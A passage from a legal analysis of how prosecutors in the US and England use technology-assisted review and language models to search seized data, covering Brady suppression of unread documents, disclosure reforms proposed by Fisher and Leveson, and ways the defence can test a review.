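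Under that approach, the finance manager in the fraud example might gain nothing from the email about the parents' evening, because it provides an alibi only when read with the login records. American courts also disagree about whether prosecutors must disclose what the defence could find for itself, so a court could say that the manager knew about the appointment and could have asked the school for its copy. The email in which the main witness blames him for her missed promotion is a better basis for a claim, because it damages her credibility by itself and he could not have known that she wrote it.

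### Whether a document nobody has read can be suppressed

Suppose the witness's email was on a seized server throughout the trial, but the software ranked it low and no one opened it. The email is favourable to the defendant and may have mattered. The remaining element is suppression, and American courts have not settled whether a prosecution team suppresses a document it holds but has never read.

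The closest Supreme Court authority is *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995). Curtis Kyles had been sentenced to death for murder. The police had inconsistent earlier statements from two eyewitnesses, and other evidence that pointed to a different man, but they never told the prosecutor. The court found a *Brady* violation anyway, because a prosecutor has a duty to learn of favourable evidence "known to the others acting on the government's behalf". A prosecutor is therefore responsible for a favourable statement that only a detective has read. The court did not address whether an email that only an indexing program has processed is "known" to anyone.

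Hartline and colleagues find two reasons to expect courts to treat the unread email as suppressed. First, the duty to disclose has steadily widened. It initially applied only when the defence asked for evidence, later applied without a request, and then extended to evidence that only the police had seen. Second, courts have held that prosecutors comply with *Brady* when they hand over millions of unsorted documents, including favourable ones that they may never have noticed, which suggests that withholding an unread document would count as suppression.

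Chen cites one ruling that prosecutors must examine the documents they hold for *Brady* material, and he adds that this applies however much time and money it takes. He also cites rulings that prosecutors need not discover information they were not aware of. Ferguson (2020), in *Big Data Prosecution and Brady*, treats the duty to search as clear even in large data systems, but Hartline and colleagues point out that he is discussing evidence that at least one person on the prosecution side once knew about.

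The prosecution's best authority is *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988). Police had failed to preserve clothing stained with the attacker's semen, and tests could no longer show whose it was. The Supreme Court held that losing evidence that is merely potentially useful violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. A court could also treat an unread email as merely potentially useful, but the comparison is weak because the court can read the email, while the judges in *Youngblood* had to guess what tests would have shown.

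A compromise is to weigh the cost of a search against the chance that it finds something, as a federal appeals court suggested in 1992, before *Kyles*. The duty to search would then widen as searching became cheaper. In the fraud example, a separate search for exculpatory documents might add only about 1% to the reading, once the team has something to start the search with. A judge could easily call that reasonable. Hartline and colleagues warn, however, that TAR can lower the total cost of a review while raising the cost of finding the exculpatory documents. A prosecutor who stopped when the incriminating documents ran out could then argue that continuing the search would have been disproportionate.

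### Strict liability and its critics

Hartline and colleagues want courts to adopt strict liability for the suppression element. A prosecution team that held a favourable document and failed to disclose it would have suppressed it, even if no one knew or had reason to suspect that it existed. The defendant would still have to prove that the document was favourable and that it mattered.

They argue mainly from incentives. If prosecutors are responsible only for what someone on their side knows, a team that reads less is responsible for less, and a tool that returns only incriminating evidence protects the team from claims. Strict liability removes that advantage. It also spares judges from regulating software, since a rule about results stays the same when the tools change. Their proposal would put the loss on the prosecution even when the best search misses something, because often nobody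 else could have prevented it.

Jennifer Mason McAward's study, mentioned earlier, bears on how much a rule aimed at misconduct could achieve. Her figure of 42% for unintentional violations needs careful reading. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Two New Law Review Articles Highlight Cause and Effect of Brady Violations*, all 386 of her cases are violations that courts had found. The 42%, or about 162 cases, is therefore a share of proven violations. It is not a share of all *Brady* claims, most of which fail, or of all the evidence that prosecutors fail to disclose. Intent also varied with the person responsible:

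| Who suppressed the evidence | Share of the 386 violations | Share of those in bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| A prosecutor acting alone | 49% | 66% |
| Law enforcement | 31% | 57% |

In 51% of the cases, the evidence never reached the prosecutor handling the trial. Gershowitz (2025, *Accidental Brady Violations*) studied nearly two dozen recent accidents of this kind and proposes ways to prevent them. He puts much of the blame on caseloads, and the Death Penalty Information Center quotes his example of prosecutors in Cook County, Chicago's county, with 300 or more open cases.

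The study can't show how often software misses evidence, because a document nobody reads rarely leads to a court ruling. The true share of unintentional failures may therefore be well above 42%. The study shows that honest mistakes are common even among the failures courts see, and threatening to punish dishonesty doesn't prevent them.

*Rebuilding Brady for Machine-Mediated Discovery* (2026), by law professor Andrew Chin, examines the search process. Hartline and colleagues quote his view that courts must now decide "what counts as a constitutionally adequate process for finding favorable evidence" in the state's own files. He also told them that the tendency of incriminating documents to cluster affects more than TAR, so the law may need a broader response than rules for one kind of tool.

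The two approaches would give different answers for the witness's email. Suppose the team ran separate searches, passed a seeded test and still missed it. A court that asked only whether the process was adequate would probably reject the manager's claim, even though his trial was unfair. He could win under strict liability, which doesn't require the team to have done anything wrong. *Brady* supports strict liability here, because the Supreme Court held that the prosecutor's good faith is irrelevant. However, a process standard has the practical advantage that a judge can apply it before the trial, when nobody knows about the email and there is still time to find it.

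Critics can make several objections to strict liability, most obviously that it demands something prosecutors can't deliver. No method guarantees that a team will find every exculpatory document among four million. But the rule doesn't punish prosecutors for failing. The usual consequence is a new trial, and courts order one only if the missed document might have changed the result.

A stronger objection is that convictions might never become final. Search tools improve every year, and a prisoner could ask for a new search of old data each time. The manager's case might reopen a decade later, when witnesses have died or forgotten. The requirement to show prejudice would defeat most of these claims, as it does now, but somebody would still have to run the searches and hear the arguments. Courts could limit these claims by requiring the prisoner to produce an actual document before the rule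 applies.

Prosecutors might also respond by collecting less. A team that is responsible for everything on a server has a reason to copy only the folders that look incriminating, and *Brady* does not cover an email that nobody seizes. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that more precise investigations gather less evidence that could help the defence.

Strict liability would probably do little by itself to make anyone search harder. If one missed document in a hundred surfaced, and defendants then won as often as in the NACDL sample, prosecutors would face a consequence for about one missed document in 700. The one in a hundred is a guess, and the real figure could be lower. American prosecutors also have immunity from damages claims over *Brady* violations. Strict liability is still the fairer rule for a defendant who discovers the email.

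### Data outside the warrant

A separate objection is privacy, because some of the unread documents belong to people the government had no right to search. In the accounting-firm case described earlier, the agents kept the files outside their warrant. The Fourth Amendment barred them from searching those files, even for evidence that *Brady* might require them to disclose.

Hartline and colleagues set out three ways to resolve the conflict. Courts could decide that the government doesn't legally possess files outside the warrant, so *Brady* doesn't apply to them. They could apply *Brady* to everything on the copied drives. Or they could adopt the encounter rule, which applies *Brady* only to what investigators come across while sorting.

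Applying *Brady* to everything protects defendants best, and the exclusionary rule could limit the abuse. If agents searching for defence evidence found something incriminating, a court might bar its use at trial. A search aimed only at exculpatory documents would also expose fewer private files than a general one. But this would do little for an innocent client of the accounting firm whose tax records an agent had still read.

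The privacy objection largely disappears if the files belong to the defendant, because he can consent to the search or ask for a copy and have his own lawyers search it. The difficult cases involve other people's files. A new warrant usually won't help, because a judge issues one on probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and an alibi is evidence that the defendant did not commit the crime. Some warrants make evidence that helps the defendant easier to miss, either by requiring a search method designed only to find incriminating material or by keeping the investigators who know the case from sorting the files.

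### Handing over everything

A prosecutor can avoid most of these questions by giving the defence the whole collection. The US Justice Department's manual advises prosecutors to consider this when they have large volumes of evidence from third parties, in case a well-intentioned review misses something. Hartline and colleagues report that most lower courts accept this approach if the prosecution does not pad the collection to hide favourable evidence and the defence can search it.

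The leading example is the appeal of Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron. Prosecutors had given his lawyers several hundred million pages, which he argued amounted to suppression. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected that argument, partly because the file was searchable, both sides had equal access to it, and prosecutors had picked out documents they thought important. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), another appeals court approved a handover of millions of pages in an awkward format, because it saw no bad faith and the defence had shown it could cope.

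A minority of judges want prosecutors to identify evidence that helps the defendant as well as disclose it. In *United States v. Salyer* (2010), where the defence team was small, a magistrate judge wrote that "'disclosure,' in order to be meaningful, requires 'identification' as well". In *United States v. Saffarinia* (2020), the prosecution of a former official at the housing department's watchdog, prosecutors had produced about 3.5 million pages, and a judge in Washington ordered them to point out any *Brady* material they knew of. Even under this order, the prosecutors in the fraud example could have complied without opening the witness's email, because the order covered only what they knew.

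A bulk handover therefore moves both the work of searching and the risk of missing evidence to the defence. Once the manager's lawyer has the four million documents, the prosecution has not suppressed the email. If the lawyer misses it too, the manager can only claim that his own lawyer was incompetent, and he would have to prove both the incompetence and its effect on the result. Criminal Legal News' *Buried in Plain Sight* objects that "'We gave you everything' becomes a way of saying 'we identified nothing.'"

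Equal access to the evidence means little when one side has a review team and the other has a single lawyer with a laptop. Hartline and colleagues expect courts to have more reason to accept bulk handovers if defence lawyers have TAR as good as the government's, but think courts may decide that prosecutors should do the searching if prosecutors have much better tools. The comparison should include money and time as well as software, since Braun, Turner and Wright found that many defence lawyers never open the evidence they receive.

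Still, a handover has an advantage over a search by the prosecution alone. The manager knows that the witness disliked him, and his lawyer would look for her messages early. The best arrangement is for prosecutors to hand over what privacy law allows, search the same material themselves, and list what they find. Chen argues that federal trial judges can already order reasonable steps like these under the rules on criminal discovery and their general authority over their courts. Since 2020, a statute has also required judges in every federal criminal case to issue an order reminding prosecutors of *Brady*, and judges can punish a breach without waiting for an appeal.

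### England and Wales

English law is clearer about who has to search. The code of practice under the 1996 Act requires investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point towards or away from the suspect. An officer who learns that the manager blames a colleague must look into that claim, even though the result may help the defence. Whether an inquiry is reasonable depends on the circumstances, including its cost and how likely it is to produce evidence.

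*R v R* (2015) applied this to about seven terabytes of data on seized computers, more than anyone could read. Disclosure had gone so badly that the trial judge stopped the prosecution, but the Court of Appeal allowed it to continue. It held that the duty does not require the impossible, so prosecutors with vast digital holdings may use search terms and samples and need not list every item. The law sets the result they must achieve but lets them choose the method. But they must take charge of disclosure from the start, explain their approach and involve the defence early, and the judge must manage the process firmly.

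The judgment allows sampling but doesn't require a prosecutor to measure recall or set a level that a search must reach. A team can therefore follow *R v R* and still use search terms that miss most of the relevant documents, if nobody notices the problem. In the G4S case, the defence could see the search terms, as the court recommended, but lawyers on both sides still overlooked the punctuation fault.

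A defendant who thinks something is missing can apply to the judge under section 8 of the Act. He must first serve a defence statement, and he needs reasonable cause to believe that the prosecution has material it should have disclosed. The court rules require the application to describe the material and explain the grounds for that belief. Section 8 covers material that the police hold and the prosecutor could ask to see, even if no prosecutor has read it.

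The difficult part is describing the documents. The manager could describe the email about the parents' evening, because he wrote it, but he couldn't describe an email from the witness that he has never heard of. His best course is to ask for a narrow class of documents and tie it to his defence. He might ask for the witness's messages about him in the month after she missed her promotion, and explain that a colleague remembers her complaining. A judge is much less likely to order a new search merely because the collection is large and software makes mistakes. Like *Schulte*, section 8 requires a person who can't see the unread documents to give a specific reason for looking at them.

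After a conviction, the English Court of Appeal asks whether the verdict is unsafe. In a disclosure case, that usually depends on whether the missing material might have led the jury to a different result. It makes no difference whether anyone on the prosecution side knew about the material, so the American dispute over unread documents hardly arises. In effect, the court already applies the rule that Hartline and colleagues propose, with a similar requirement to show harm.

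Very serious failures are an exception. When the court quashed 39 convictions in the Post Office Horizon scandal in April 2021, it held that the defendants could not have had fair trials and that prosecuting them at all had been an affront to justice. The second ground allows a court to quash a conviction without a detailed inquiry into what the jury would have done. It is meant for grave misconduct, so an honest mistake with a ranking tool would be unlikely to qualify.

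### Separating the burdens

Courts and lawyers often speak of "the burden" as if there were one. The duty to search, the duty to check the search and the need to prove harm are different things, and the law can give them to different people:

| | Who must search | Who must check the search | Who must show harm or a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civil cases | The party holding the documents, to a reasonable and proportionate standard | The same party, by its own methods unless an agreement or order sets them | The opponent, who usually needs a specific deficiency to see the figures |
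| US criminal cases | The prosecution, for what its team knows; unsettled for unread documents | Nobody, unless a judge orders it | The defendant, who must show a reasonable probability of a different result |
| England and Wales | Investigators and prosecutors, along all reasonable lines of inquiry | Nobody has a general duty to measure what the search missed | The defendant, who needs reasonable cause under section 8 and an unsafe conviction on appeal |

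The prosecution usually benefits when people confuse whether a search was adequate with whether its failures harmed the defendant. For example, the Serious Fraud Office's statements that no conviction is in doubt are about harm, and don't establish how good its original searches were. A defendant who can't name a missing document has failed to prove harm, but that isn't evidence that the search worked.

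There are good reasons to leave the burden of showing harm with a convicted defendant. A new trial is hard on victims and witnesses, and many undisclosed documents would have made no difference to the outcome. These reasons don't apply to checking the search. Only the prosecution has the unread documents, the index and the records of what reviewers rejected, so the defence can't check it unless it receives everything. The check is also practical, since the blind sample described earlier would add only about 2% to the reading in the fraud example.

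A judge can order that check before trial without deciding whether an unread document counts as suppressed, and without requiring the defendant to show that anything is missing. If the review fails the check, the team can still repeat the search before the jury hears the case.

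## What the prosecution should reveal about its tools, and how the defence can test them

Defence lawyers need to know how the prosecution carried out a review before they can ask for a check on it, and judges need to know before they can order a sensible one. In the fraud example, they would need to know that software set aside 3.6 million documents, what the team told it to look for and whether anyone tested it. English prosecutors already explain some of this in the Disclosure Management Document (DMD). Fisher notes that academics who compare this openness with other countries' systems consider it unique. The DMD still leaves gaps. In the G4S case, it listed the search terms, but the defence did not learn how the software treated punctuation.

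### What Fisher and Leveson proposed

In his March 2025 review, Fisher wanted the law to permit more technology and require more openness about it. He proposed changing the code of practice under the 1996 Act so that police could use software to find relevant material and pick out items that might meet the disclosure test. Prosecutors could also use it when applying the test to a large volume of material. The defence could still object to the method, but would have to do so early and link the objection to its defence statement. Fisher thought the Post Office scandal had understandably made people distrust such systems, so prosecutors had to be honest about how they configure, operate and check their tools.

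Under Fisher's plan, the prosecution would serve the DMD no later than seven days before the plea hearing, at which the defendant enters a plea and a Crown Court judge plans the case. The document would name the technology used and the steps taken to check its quality. An officer would also certify what the team had done to configure the software correctly and use it competently. Some prosecutors told Fisher that seven days was impractical. He replied that they could at least state what types of material they had seized, how they meant to analyse it and with what software, and add the rest later.

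For the largest cases Fisher designed an Intensive Disclosure Regime:

1. The judge hears both sides at the plea hearing and decides whether the case needs the regime.
2. The prosecution serves an updated DMD with full details of how it has configured its tools and how it operates them. The judge can order more detail.
3. The defence replies in writing. It identifies the issues for trial, accepts or disputes the search methods and proposes further material to review.
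4. About four weeks after the reply and the defence statement, the judge holds a hearing to settle what is still in dispute. The hearing also covers what the defence will learn about the software and whether it can use it.

At present, English courts encourage defendants to discuss disclosure but generally can't oblige them to. Under the new regime, a defendant who refused would risk adverse consequences. Some academics and defence lawyers object to case management in general, arguing that making defendants reveal their case early interferes with the right to silence. Fisher acknowledges this objection but answers that the stronger duties would bind both sides. The exchange would also help a team search for evidence such as the manager's alibi, but it is fair only if the prosecution goes first and reveals enough for the defence to answer.

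Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, published the second part of his *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* in February 2026. He recommended letting the defence propose search terms for unused material, subject to the judge's decision, and requiring the prosecution to disclose the results. He also wanted to limit the Intensive Disclosure Regime to cases that meet the test in section 29 of the 1996 Act, which covers preparatory hearings in complex, serious or long cases. Fisher had preferred to leave the choice of cases to the judge.

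### What the government decided

The Home Office answered both reviews on 14 July 2026:

| Proposal | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to read every item | Accepted; the code will change | Investigators risk being overwhelmed by volume |
| A protocol on AI for all agencies | Accepted | People must be able to audit and scrutinise the tools |
| A working group that includes the defence | Accepted with changes | Existing groups may already do some of the work |
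| DMD seven days before the plea hearing | Possible pilot | A rigid deadline could produce worse documents |
| Fuller DMDs | Accepted in principle | Only details relevant to the case should be compulsory |
| Certification by a named officer | Organisation-wide assurance preferred | Police and prosecutors had concerns about personal certification |
| Intensive Disclosure Regime | Government will explore a pilot | Costs and benefits are unknown |
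| Search terms proposed by the defence | Accepted in principle | Requests could cause delay and extra work |
| Returning a defendant's own data without listing it | Rejected in its current form | Police would have to copy whole devices, and already have backlogs |

The government's decisions are firmer on helping the prosecution search than on helping the defence check the search. It will change the code, but it has only committed to "exploring" a pilot of the regime in which a judge would examine the tools. It did note that Southwark Crown Court, which hears many large fraud cases, already uses similar measures.

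In *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm*, Eddison-Cook (2026), a lawyer at Peters & Peters, describes the change to the code as the first official approval for prosecutors to identify material without any human review. This slightly overstates the change, since the Home Office insists that software must assist professional judgement and not replace it. But the description is accurate for documents the software doesn't flag, which matter most to a defendant. Eddison-Cook welcomes the defence's place on the new forum.

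The forum will have two groups, however. In one, police and other agencies will discuss standards for deploying and configuring tools. In the other, defence lawyers and judges will join them to discuss transparency and fair trials. The Home Office expects the forum as a whole to agree measures of accuracy. Defence lawyers should press to take part in that work, because overall recall, for example, is almost no guide to how well a tool finds exculpatory documents.

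The planned protocol will cover human oversight, testing and record-keeping, and will build on a procedure that police and prosecutors have already agreed for using AI in investigations. Neither the amended code nor the new protocol appears to have come out by early December 2026. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Director’s Guidance on Charging, seventh edition* (2026) came out in November, but charging guidance can't amend the code, which is secondary legislation. Keir Starmer's government, which made the promises, left office later in the year. Eddison-Cook expects lawyers to encounter the tools in live cases well before the rules are final, because the government plans to pilot the tools first.

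### Who vouches for the software

Fisher argued that prosecutors who want to use AI must be willing to use it openly. He thought a chief technology officer or a senior disclosure officer could certify how the team had set it up. The agencies' reluctance is understandable, because a disclosure officer rarely knows how a supplier's index works. In the G4S case, an officer could have signed such a certificate in good faith without understanding the punctuation rule.

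Organisation-wide assurance might not have caught the fault either, because the SFO's own guidance described the rule. A general test of a tool also cannot show what happened to the data in one case. It can show that a particular version of the software finds names inside email addresses, but not that every container in the London Mining case opened, or that a team remembered to ask a language model about alibis.

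The better solution is to divide the work between the organisation and the case team. The organisation can test each version of a tool and give the results to the defence in every case that uses it. The case team can report what happened to its own data. For example, an officer can certify that 4,012,000 files went in and 12,000 failed to load, because he can check those numbers without understanding the software.

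Training would help whoever signs. Fisher proposed an accreditation scheme for senior disclosure officers that would include the use of AI and search tools. The Home Office declined to create a universal scheme after police warned that it could be expensive and put people off the job. It will consider training modules instead. These may produce better officers, but they don't give the defence an independent opinion of the software. Eddison-Cook suggests a statutory regulator like the one for forensic science, though he worries that it would fall behind the technology or become a formality. Private firms could start assessing the software sooner, but some of them sell review tools to the agencies that use it.

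### What the European Court of Human Rights requires

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the United Kingdom, entitles every defendant to adequate time and facilities to prepare a defence. The European Court of Human Rights applied this to electronic searches in *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019). Four business executives had been convicted over a share deal in Kaupþing, an Icelandic bank that collapsed in 2008. Investigators had searched a huge collection of data with the e-discovery system Clearwell and tagged the documents that looked relevant. They then searched the tagged documents again, with Clearwell and by hand, to choose what went into the investigation file. According to ECHRCaseLaw, the executives had seen the evidence used in court, but complained that they could not see the full collection and that the prosecution alone had decided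 what was relevant.

The court treated the full collection and the tagged documents differently. Prosecutors did not know what the full collection contained, so in the court's view they had no advantage over the defence with it. The court compared the unread data to evidence that nobody had gathered. Even so, it said that letting the defence help set the search criteria would in principle be an important safeguard. The prosecution had more of an advantage with the tagged documents, because investigators had already examined them. The court thought that the defence should in principle have been able to search those for helpful evidence, especially as another search would have been technically simple.

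The European Court of Human Rights still found no violation over the data. The executives had not asked an Icelandic court to order access or further searches, and they had not identified an issue that more searching might have clarified. The Court did find a separate violation because a judge in the Icelandic case had lacked impartiality.

*Rook v. Germany*, decided seven weeks later, concerned a former manager at an electronics retailer convicted of taking bribes. The investigation had produced about 14 million electronic files and tens of thousands of intercepted calls. The court held that his lawyers needed an effective opportunity to analyse the data and find what mattered, but did not need to be able to read and listen to every item. It found that they had had that opportunity.

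Together, the judgments support a defence lawyer who asks early to help choose the search criteria, gives a reason and goes to a judge if the prosecution refuses. They do not give the defence a right to the whole collection or to a recall figure. The comparison with evidence nobody gathered looks weaker when a language model has read and scored every document. Being able to sort four million documents by a question of their choice gives prosecutors a considerable advantage over a defence that can't, even if nobody has opened most of the documents. The Strasbourg court did not have to consider that situation in either case.

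### The gap in American guidance

American defendants have less official guidance to cite. Hartline and colleagues found that the 2026 version of the Justice Department's manual still did not mention technology-assisted review (TAR). In 2012 the department and defence lawyers published a protocol for electronic evidence in federal criminal cases. The protocol requires prosecutors to provide large collections in an accessible format with a table of contents, but it does not cover TAR, and nothing has replaced it.

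A 2015 guide for federal judges goes further and recognises that lawyers in large cases must be able to rely on review software. It also advises them to involve people with enough technical knowledge to plan the exchange of evidence. But it does not consider how the software could help or hinder a search for *Brady* material. Civil practice offers lawyers little guidance on prosecutions. Hartline and colleagues report that a 92-page survey of court decisions on TAR never mentions *Brady* and uses the word "criminal" once.

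An American judge can still order a prosecutor to explain a search, as described in the previous section. But without a standard document like the DMD, the defence has to know what to ask for.

### What a useful record contains

The record should let someone outside the team follow a document from the seized device to the decision about disclosure. For the fraud case, it would contain the following:

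| Part of the record | What the team writes down | What the defence can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Data counts and failures | Files on each device, files in the index, duplicates removed, containers that did not open | Whether some files never reached the search |
| Search terms | Each term exactly as typed, its date limits and the number of documents it matched | Whether the terms cover the defence and work as intended |
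| Instructions and model version | The full text given to the language model, its name, version and settings, and the documents it could not process | Whether anyone asked it to look for an alibi or witness bias |
| Labels used | What counted as positive, who decided, and how often a second reader disagreed | Whether helpful documents taught the tool to rank similar ones low |
| Stopping rule | The rule, the date someone wrote it and the point at which each search ended | Whether the team stopped once it had the incriminating evidence |
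| Validation results | Where each sample came from, its size and result, and every failed test | Whether "80% recall" covers the whole search or only its last stage |
| Changes over time | The date and reason for each change, and which searches the team repeated | Whether old labels survived a new defence or a new model |

Software can store much of this as the team works. Fisher notes that the file-ranking tools he describes already record every decision an officer makes. The main work is recording the reasons for those decisions, which the software doesn't capture, and making the log readable. A lawyer without technical training should get a page or two in plain language, with the full log available to an expert.

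Details of how the prosecution searched the evidence can reveal serious faults. If the supplier's name matches no documents in a case about that supplier's invoices, something is wrong with the search term or the index. The defence could see this from the number of matches for each term, but not from a list of terms alone. Likewise, the statement "we used AI to identify relevant material" does not help the manager's lawyer, but the actual instructions might show that the model looked only for false invoices.

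Prosecutors may have good reasons to withhold part of the record, for instance if the instructions to a model name an informant or describe another investigation. They can remove those passages, show the judge the full version, and give the defence the rest.

### How the defence can test a review

The easiest test uses documents the defendant already knows about. The manager may have copies of old emails on his phone, or a friend may have kept some. The defence lawyer can pick 20 from different accounts and months and ask whether each one is in the index and what label it received. If a fault had randomly removed 15% of the files, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 20 was missing. Choosing from different accounts matters because a failed container may remove only one mailbox. The test needs no special software, and the prosecution can check all 20 in an afternoon.

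**Search terms from the defence** can draw on knowledge that the prosecution lacks. The manager's lawyer might propose searching for the main witness's name near the word "promotion", or for the school's name in material from the week of an approval. English guidelines already encourage both sides to discuss search terms. Leveson's proposal would add a way to obtain the search results. According to the Home Office, police and prosecutors broadly supported the proposal but warned of extra work and delay.

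A judge can deal with that concern by limiting the reading time. If the defence's search terms match 12,000 unread documents, for example, reading them at a minute each would take 200 hours. The judge could allow that, or ask the defence to narrow the terms until they match 3,000. The search should cover documents that reviewers rejected as well as those that nobody read. It also needs a working index, which the defence in the G4S case did not have.

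**Metadata schedules** can help the defence choose what to ask for. They list the metadata stored with each file, such as its author, recipients, date, subject line and folder. Fisher notes that software can produce these lists within a few hours, while describing a very large collection by hand could take years. The government has agreed to allow metadata schedules alongside ordinary ones.

They could help the manager, who otherwise has to describe a document he has never heard of. Suppose a list shows that the witness sent 14 messages to a friend at work in the week after she missed her promotion. His lawyer can now ask for those messages and give a reason. However, Fisher and the government have in mind lists of relevant unused material, and a list that left out unread documents would omit the messages. In a large case, prosecutors could extend the list to the unreviewed set after removing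 details that would invade someone's privacy. Even then, a subject line such as "lunch?" may give no sign that the message is the most useful one in the case.

Samples of the unreviewed documents work best when the defence helps choose them, because it knows which people and dates matter to its case. A random sample is still a useful check on how well the search finds ordinary relevant documents. If the defence labels the sample, its lawyer may also recognise helpful documents that a prosecution reader would miss.

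**Seeded documents** let the defence test the whole process without reading private files. The defence lawyer can choose test documents and have a neutral person plant them in a copy of the data. To avoid revealing its case, the defence can include documents relevant to several defences it does not intend to use. If the process finds all ten of ten planted documents, this shows only that it probably finds more than about 74% of similar documents, at the 95% confidence level.

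**Access to the platform** gives the defence the most freedom, because a lawyer can follow up each finding without asking permission. Fisher recommends that defence firms get licences for the tools that investigators buy, and points out that parties in civil cases already share platforms. The platform could show the defence how many documents match a search and some of their metadata, without giving it the right to read everything. A prosecutor could then read the matches and disclose those that meet the test. The supplier would have to hide the defence's searches from the prosecution, because they would reveal the lawyer's thinking.

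**A neutral expert** can help when neither lawyer understands the software. Eddison-Cook proposes a single expert whom both sides choose, as in English civil cases, probably from an approved panel. The expert would explain to the court how the prosecution used the tools and whether it used them properly. Eddison-Cook doubts this could work in a case of four million documents, and it would cost public money each time.

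The cost is a real objection, but the size of the collection is less of a problem than he suggests, because an expert can test the process without reading the whole collection. Checking the file counts, running a set of test searches and examining the model's instructions would take about the same effort for four million documents as for one million. Reading samples would take longer, and the expert would need to know the defence case to do it, if necessary through a briefing kept confidential from the prosecution.

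The manager's lawyer should start with the known emails and a request for the record, which cost little. The answers will show whether to spend more on the index, the search terms or the model's instructions. The lawyer should ask early and in writing. The Home Office plans to ask the committee that writes the court rules to consider new factors for late applications under section 8, including how far the defence engaged with the DMD. A judge who applies that factor should also consider whether the DMD contained enough information for the defence to engage with.

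### Why it is harder to show unread documents in a criminal case

In civil cases, one side sometimes checks the other's software by looking at documents the software rejected. The employer in *Da Silva Moore* agreed to this for the documents used to train its software. A company can make that choice about its own files, and the court can order the other side to keep them confidential. But police and prosecutors mostly hold other people's files. A server seized in a fraud case may contain medical notes, messages about a divorce and the private emails of employees who have nothing to do with the alleged fraud.

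Some documents could also put people at risk. Fisher worried that a defendant might use sensitive information to intimidate a co-defendant. A sample may also contain an informant's name, evidence for a separate investigation or someone else's confidential legal advice. Prosecutors would have to check and redact the sample before the defence saw it, which takes time and again makes the defence partly dependent on the prosecution's judgement.

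Under the Jencks Act in the United States, prosecutors need not disclose a witness's earlier statements until the witness has testified for them, but they must disclose any *Brady* material in those statements sooner. A prosecutor might use TAR to find that material, and would then be unwilling to show the defence the statements the tool rejected. Hartline and colleagues say prosecutors need to be most careful in this situation, because the defence can't check how the tool sorted the statements.

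Having a neutral lawyer read the sample under a duty of confidentiality avoids most of these difficulties. Another approach is to show fewer documents, chosen to reveal as much as possible.

### Protocols that limit what is revealed

*Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (Jinshuo Dong, Jason Hartline and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan, 2022) presents a method for civil cases. The side with the documents must hand over everything relevant and show only the irrelevant documents needed to prove that it has done so.

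Suppose a single ranking places every relevant document above every irrelevant one, and the prosecution says where the relevant ones end. The defence needs to see only the first document below that point. If it is irrelevant, so is everything below it, but if it is relevant, the prosecution has drawn the line too high.

With more than one dimension, the boundary can tilt as well as move, so the defence has to see more documents. The method assumes that a straight boundary separates all the relevant documents from the irrelevant ones. It then works as follows:

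1. The prosecution labels every document and hands over the relevant ones.
2. Software takes each rejected document in turn and asks whether a straight boundary could put it with the relevant documents while leaving all the other rejected ones on the far side.
3. The defence, or a neutral reader, sees only the documents for which the answer is yes.
4. If one of them turns out to be relevant, the labels were wrong and the court can order a wider check.

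If the assumption holds, this will always expose a false set of labels. If we gradually move the boundary that fits the prosecution's labels to the true boundary, correctly labelled documents stay on the same side, while wrongly rejected ones cross one at a time. When the first one crosses, it is the only rejected document on the relevant side, so step 2 selects it for showing.

Real collections are messier, and people disagree about which documents are relevant. *Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and two co-authors, 2024) aims to ensure that the other side receives nearly all the relevant documents even if no boundary separates them perfectly from the irrelevant ones. The paper also shows how the number of irrelevant documents to reveal depends on the gap between the two groups. The other side may not need to see any if the gap is wide, but may need to see all of them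 if it is very narrow.

The words "nearly all" are a serious weakness when the evidence is exculpatory. A 1% error among the 200,000 relevant documents in the fraud case would be 2,000 documents, fifty times the number of exculpatory ones. The assumption of a single straight boundary is also doubtful. In several of the simulations described earlier, exculpatory documents lay in scattered groups that no straight line could separate from the rest. In that situation, the email about the parents' evening could be far from the boundary, and the protocol would never select it to be shown.

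The method may work better if the team runs it separately for each kind of exculpatory evidence, such as alibi or witness bias, because a simple boundary is more likely to separate each kind from the other documents. Someone who knows the defence would still have to judge the selected documents. Until researchers try this on realistic criminal data, the method is best used to check the search for relevant material while exposing few private files, and seeded tests are best used for the rarer documents.

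### Unequal resources and the risk of gaming

A right to test the software is of little use to defence lawyers who can't afford the testing. The government plans to spend £115 million over three years on AI and automation for the police, but its response to the two reviews includes no comparable sum for defence lawyers. Since 2021, legal aid has covered some defence work before charge, but the Home Office admits that few lawyers claim it. Ministers will consider how to encourage more claims and simplify applications. Eddison-Cook expects the gap between the two sides to widen as agencies adopt tools quickly and small firms try to work out what went wrong.

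Fisher wanted the defence to have the fullest possible access to technology so that both sides could compete on equal terms. Licences to use it would help larger firms, but a sole practitioner also needs time and someone to explain the results. A record with the same headings in every case would probably help more people for less money. Lawyers could learn the format once, and one expert could advise many of them. Judges could reserve the more expensive tests for cases where the record shows a problem or the volume of evidence is unusually large.

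Hartline and colleagues report that Neel Guha, Peter Henderson and Diego Zambrano described at least six ways in which lawyers in civil litigation could use e-discovery tools to hide damaging documents while appearing to follow the rules. In all of them, the side that operates the tool hides the documents. In a criminal case that side is the prosecution, so their work is a reason to give the defence more information about the settings, even though people who know how a tool works may be able to manipulate it.

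The defence can't change what is already on a seized server, but it could propose hundreds of vague search terms to delay the trial. A limit on reading time prevents that without keeping the settings secret. Future offenders are harder to deal with, because if they learned that a tool skips files above a certain size, they could hide evidence in large files. Prosecutors should fix a weakness like that anyway, since it could also hide evidence that helps a defendant. Until they do, they can describe it to the lawyers in the case without publishing it. Keeping settings secret also offers limited protection. Fisher cites a decade-old report that sophisticated criminals were already creating masses of material and marking incriminating documents as legally privileged.

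The test documents need to stay secret until the test is over, so that reviewers can't take extra care with them. The prosecution should therefore reveal its settings before the test, and the neutral person should reveal the test documents afterwards.

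## Summarising evidence for people who decide

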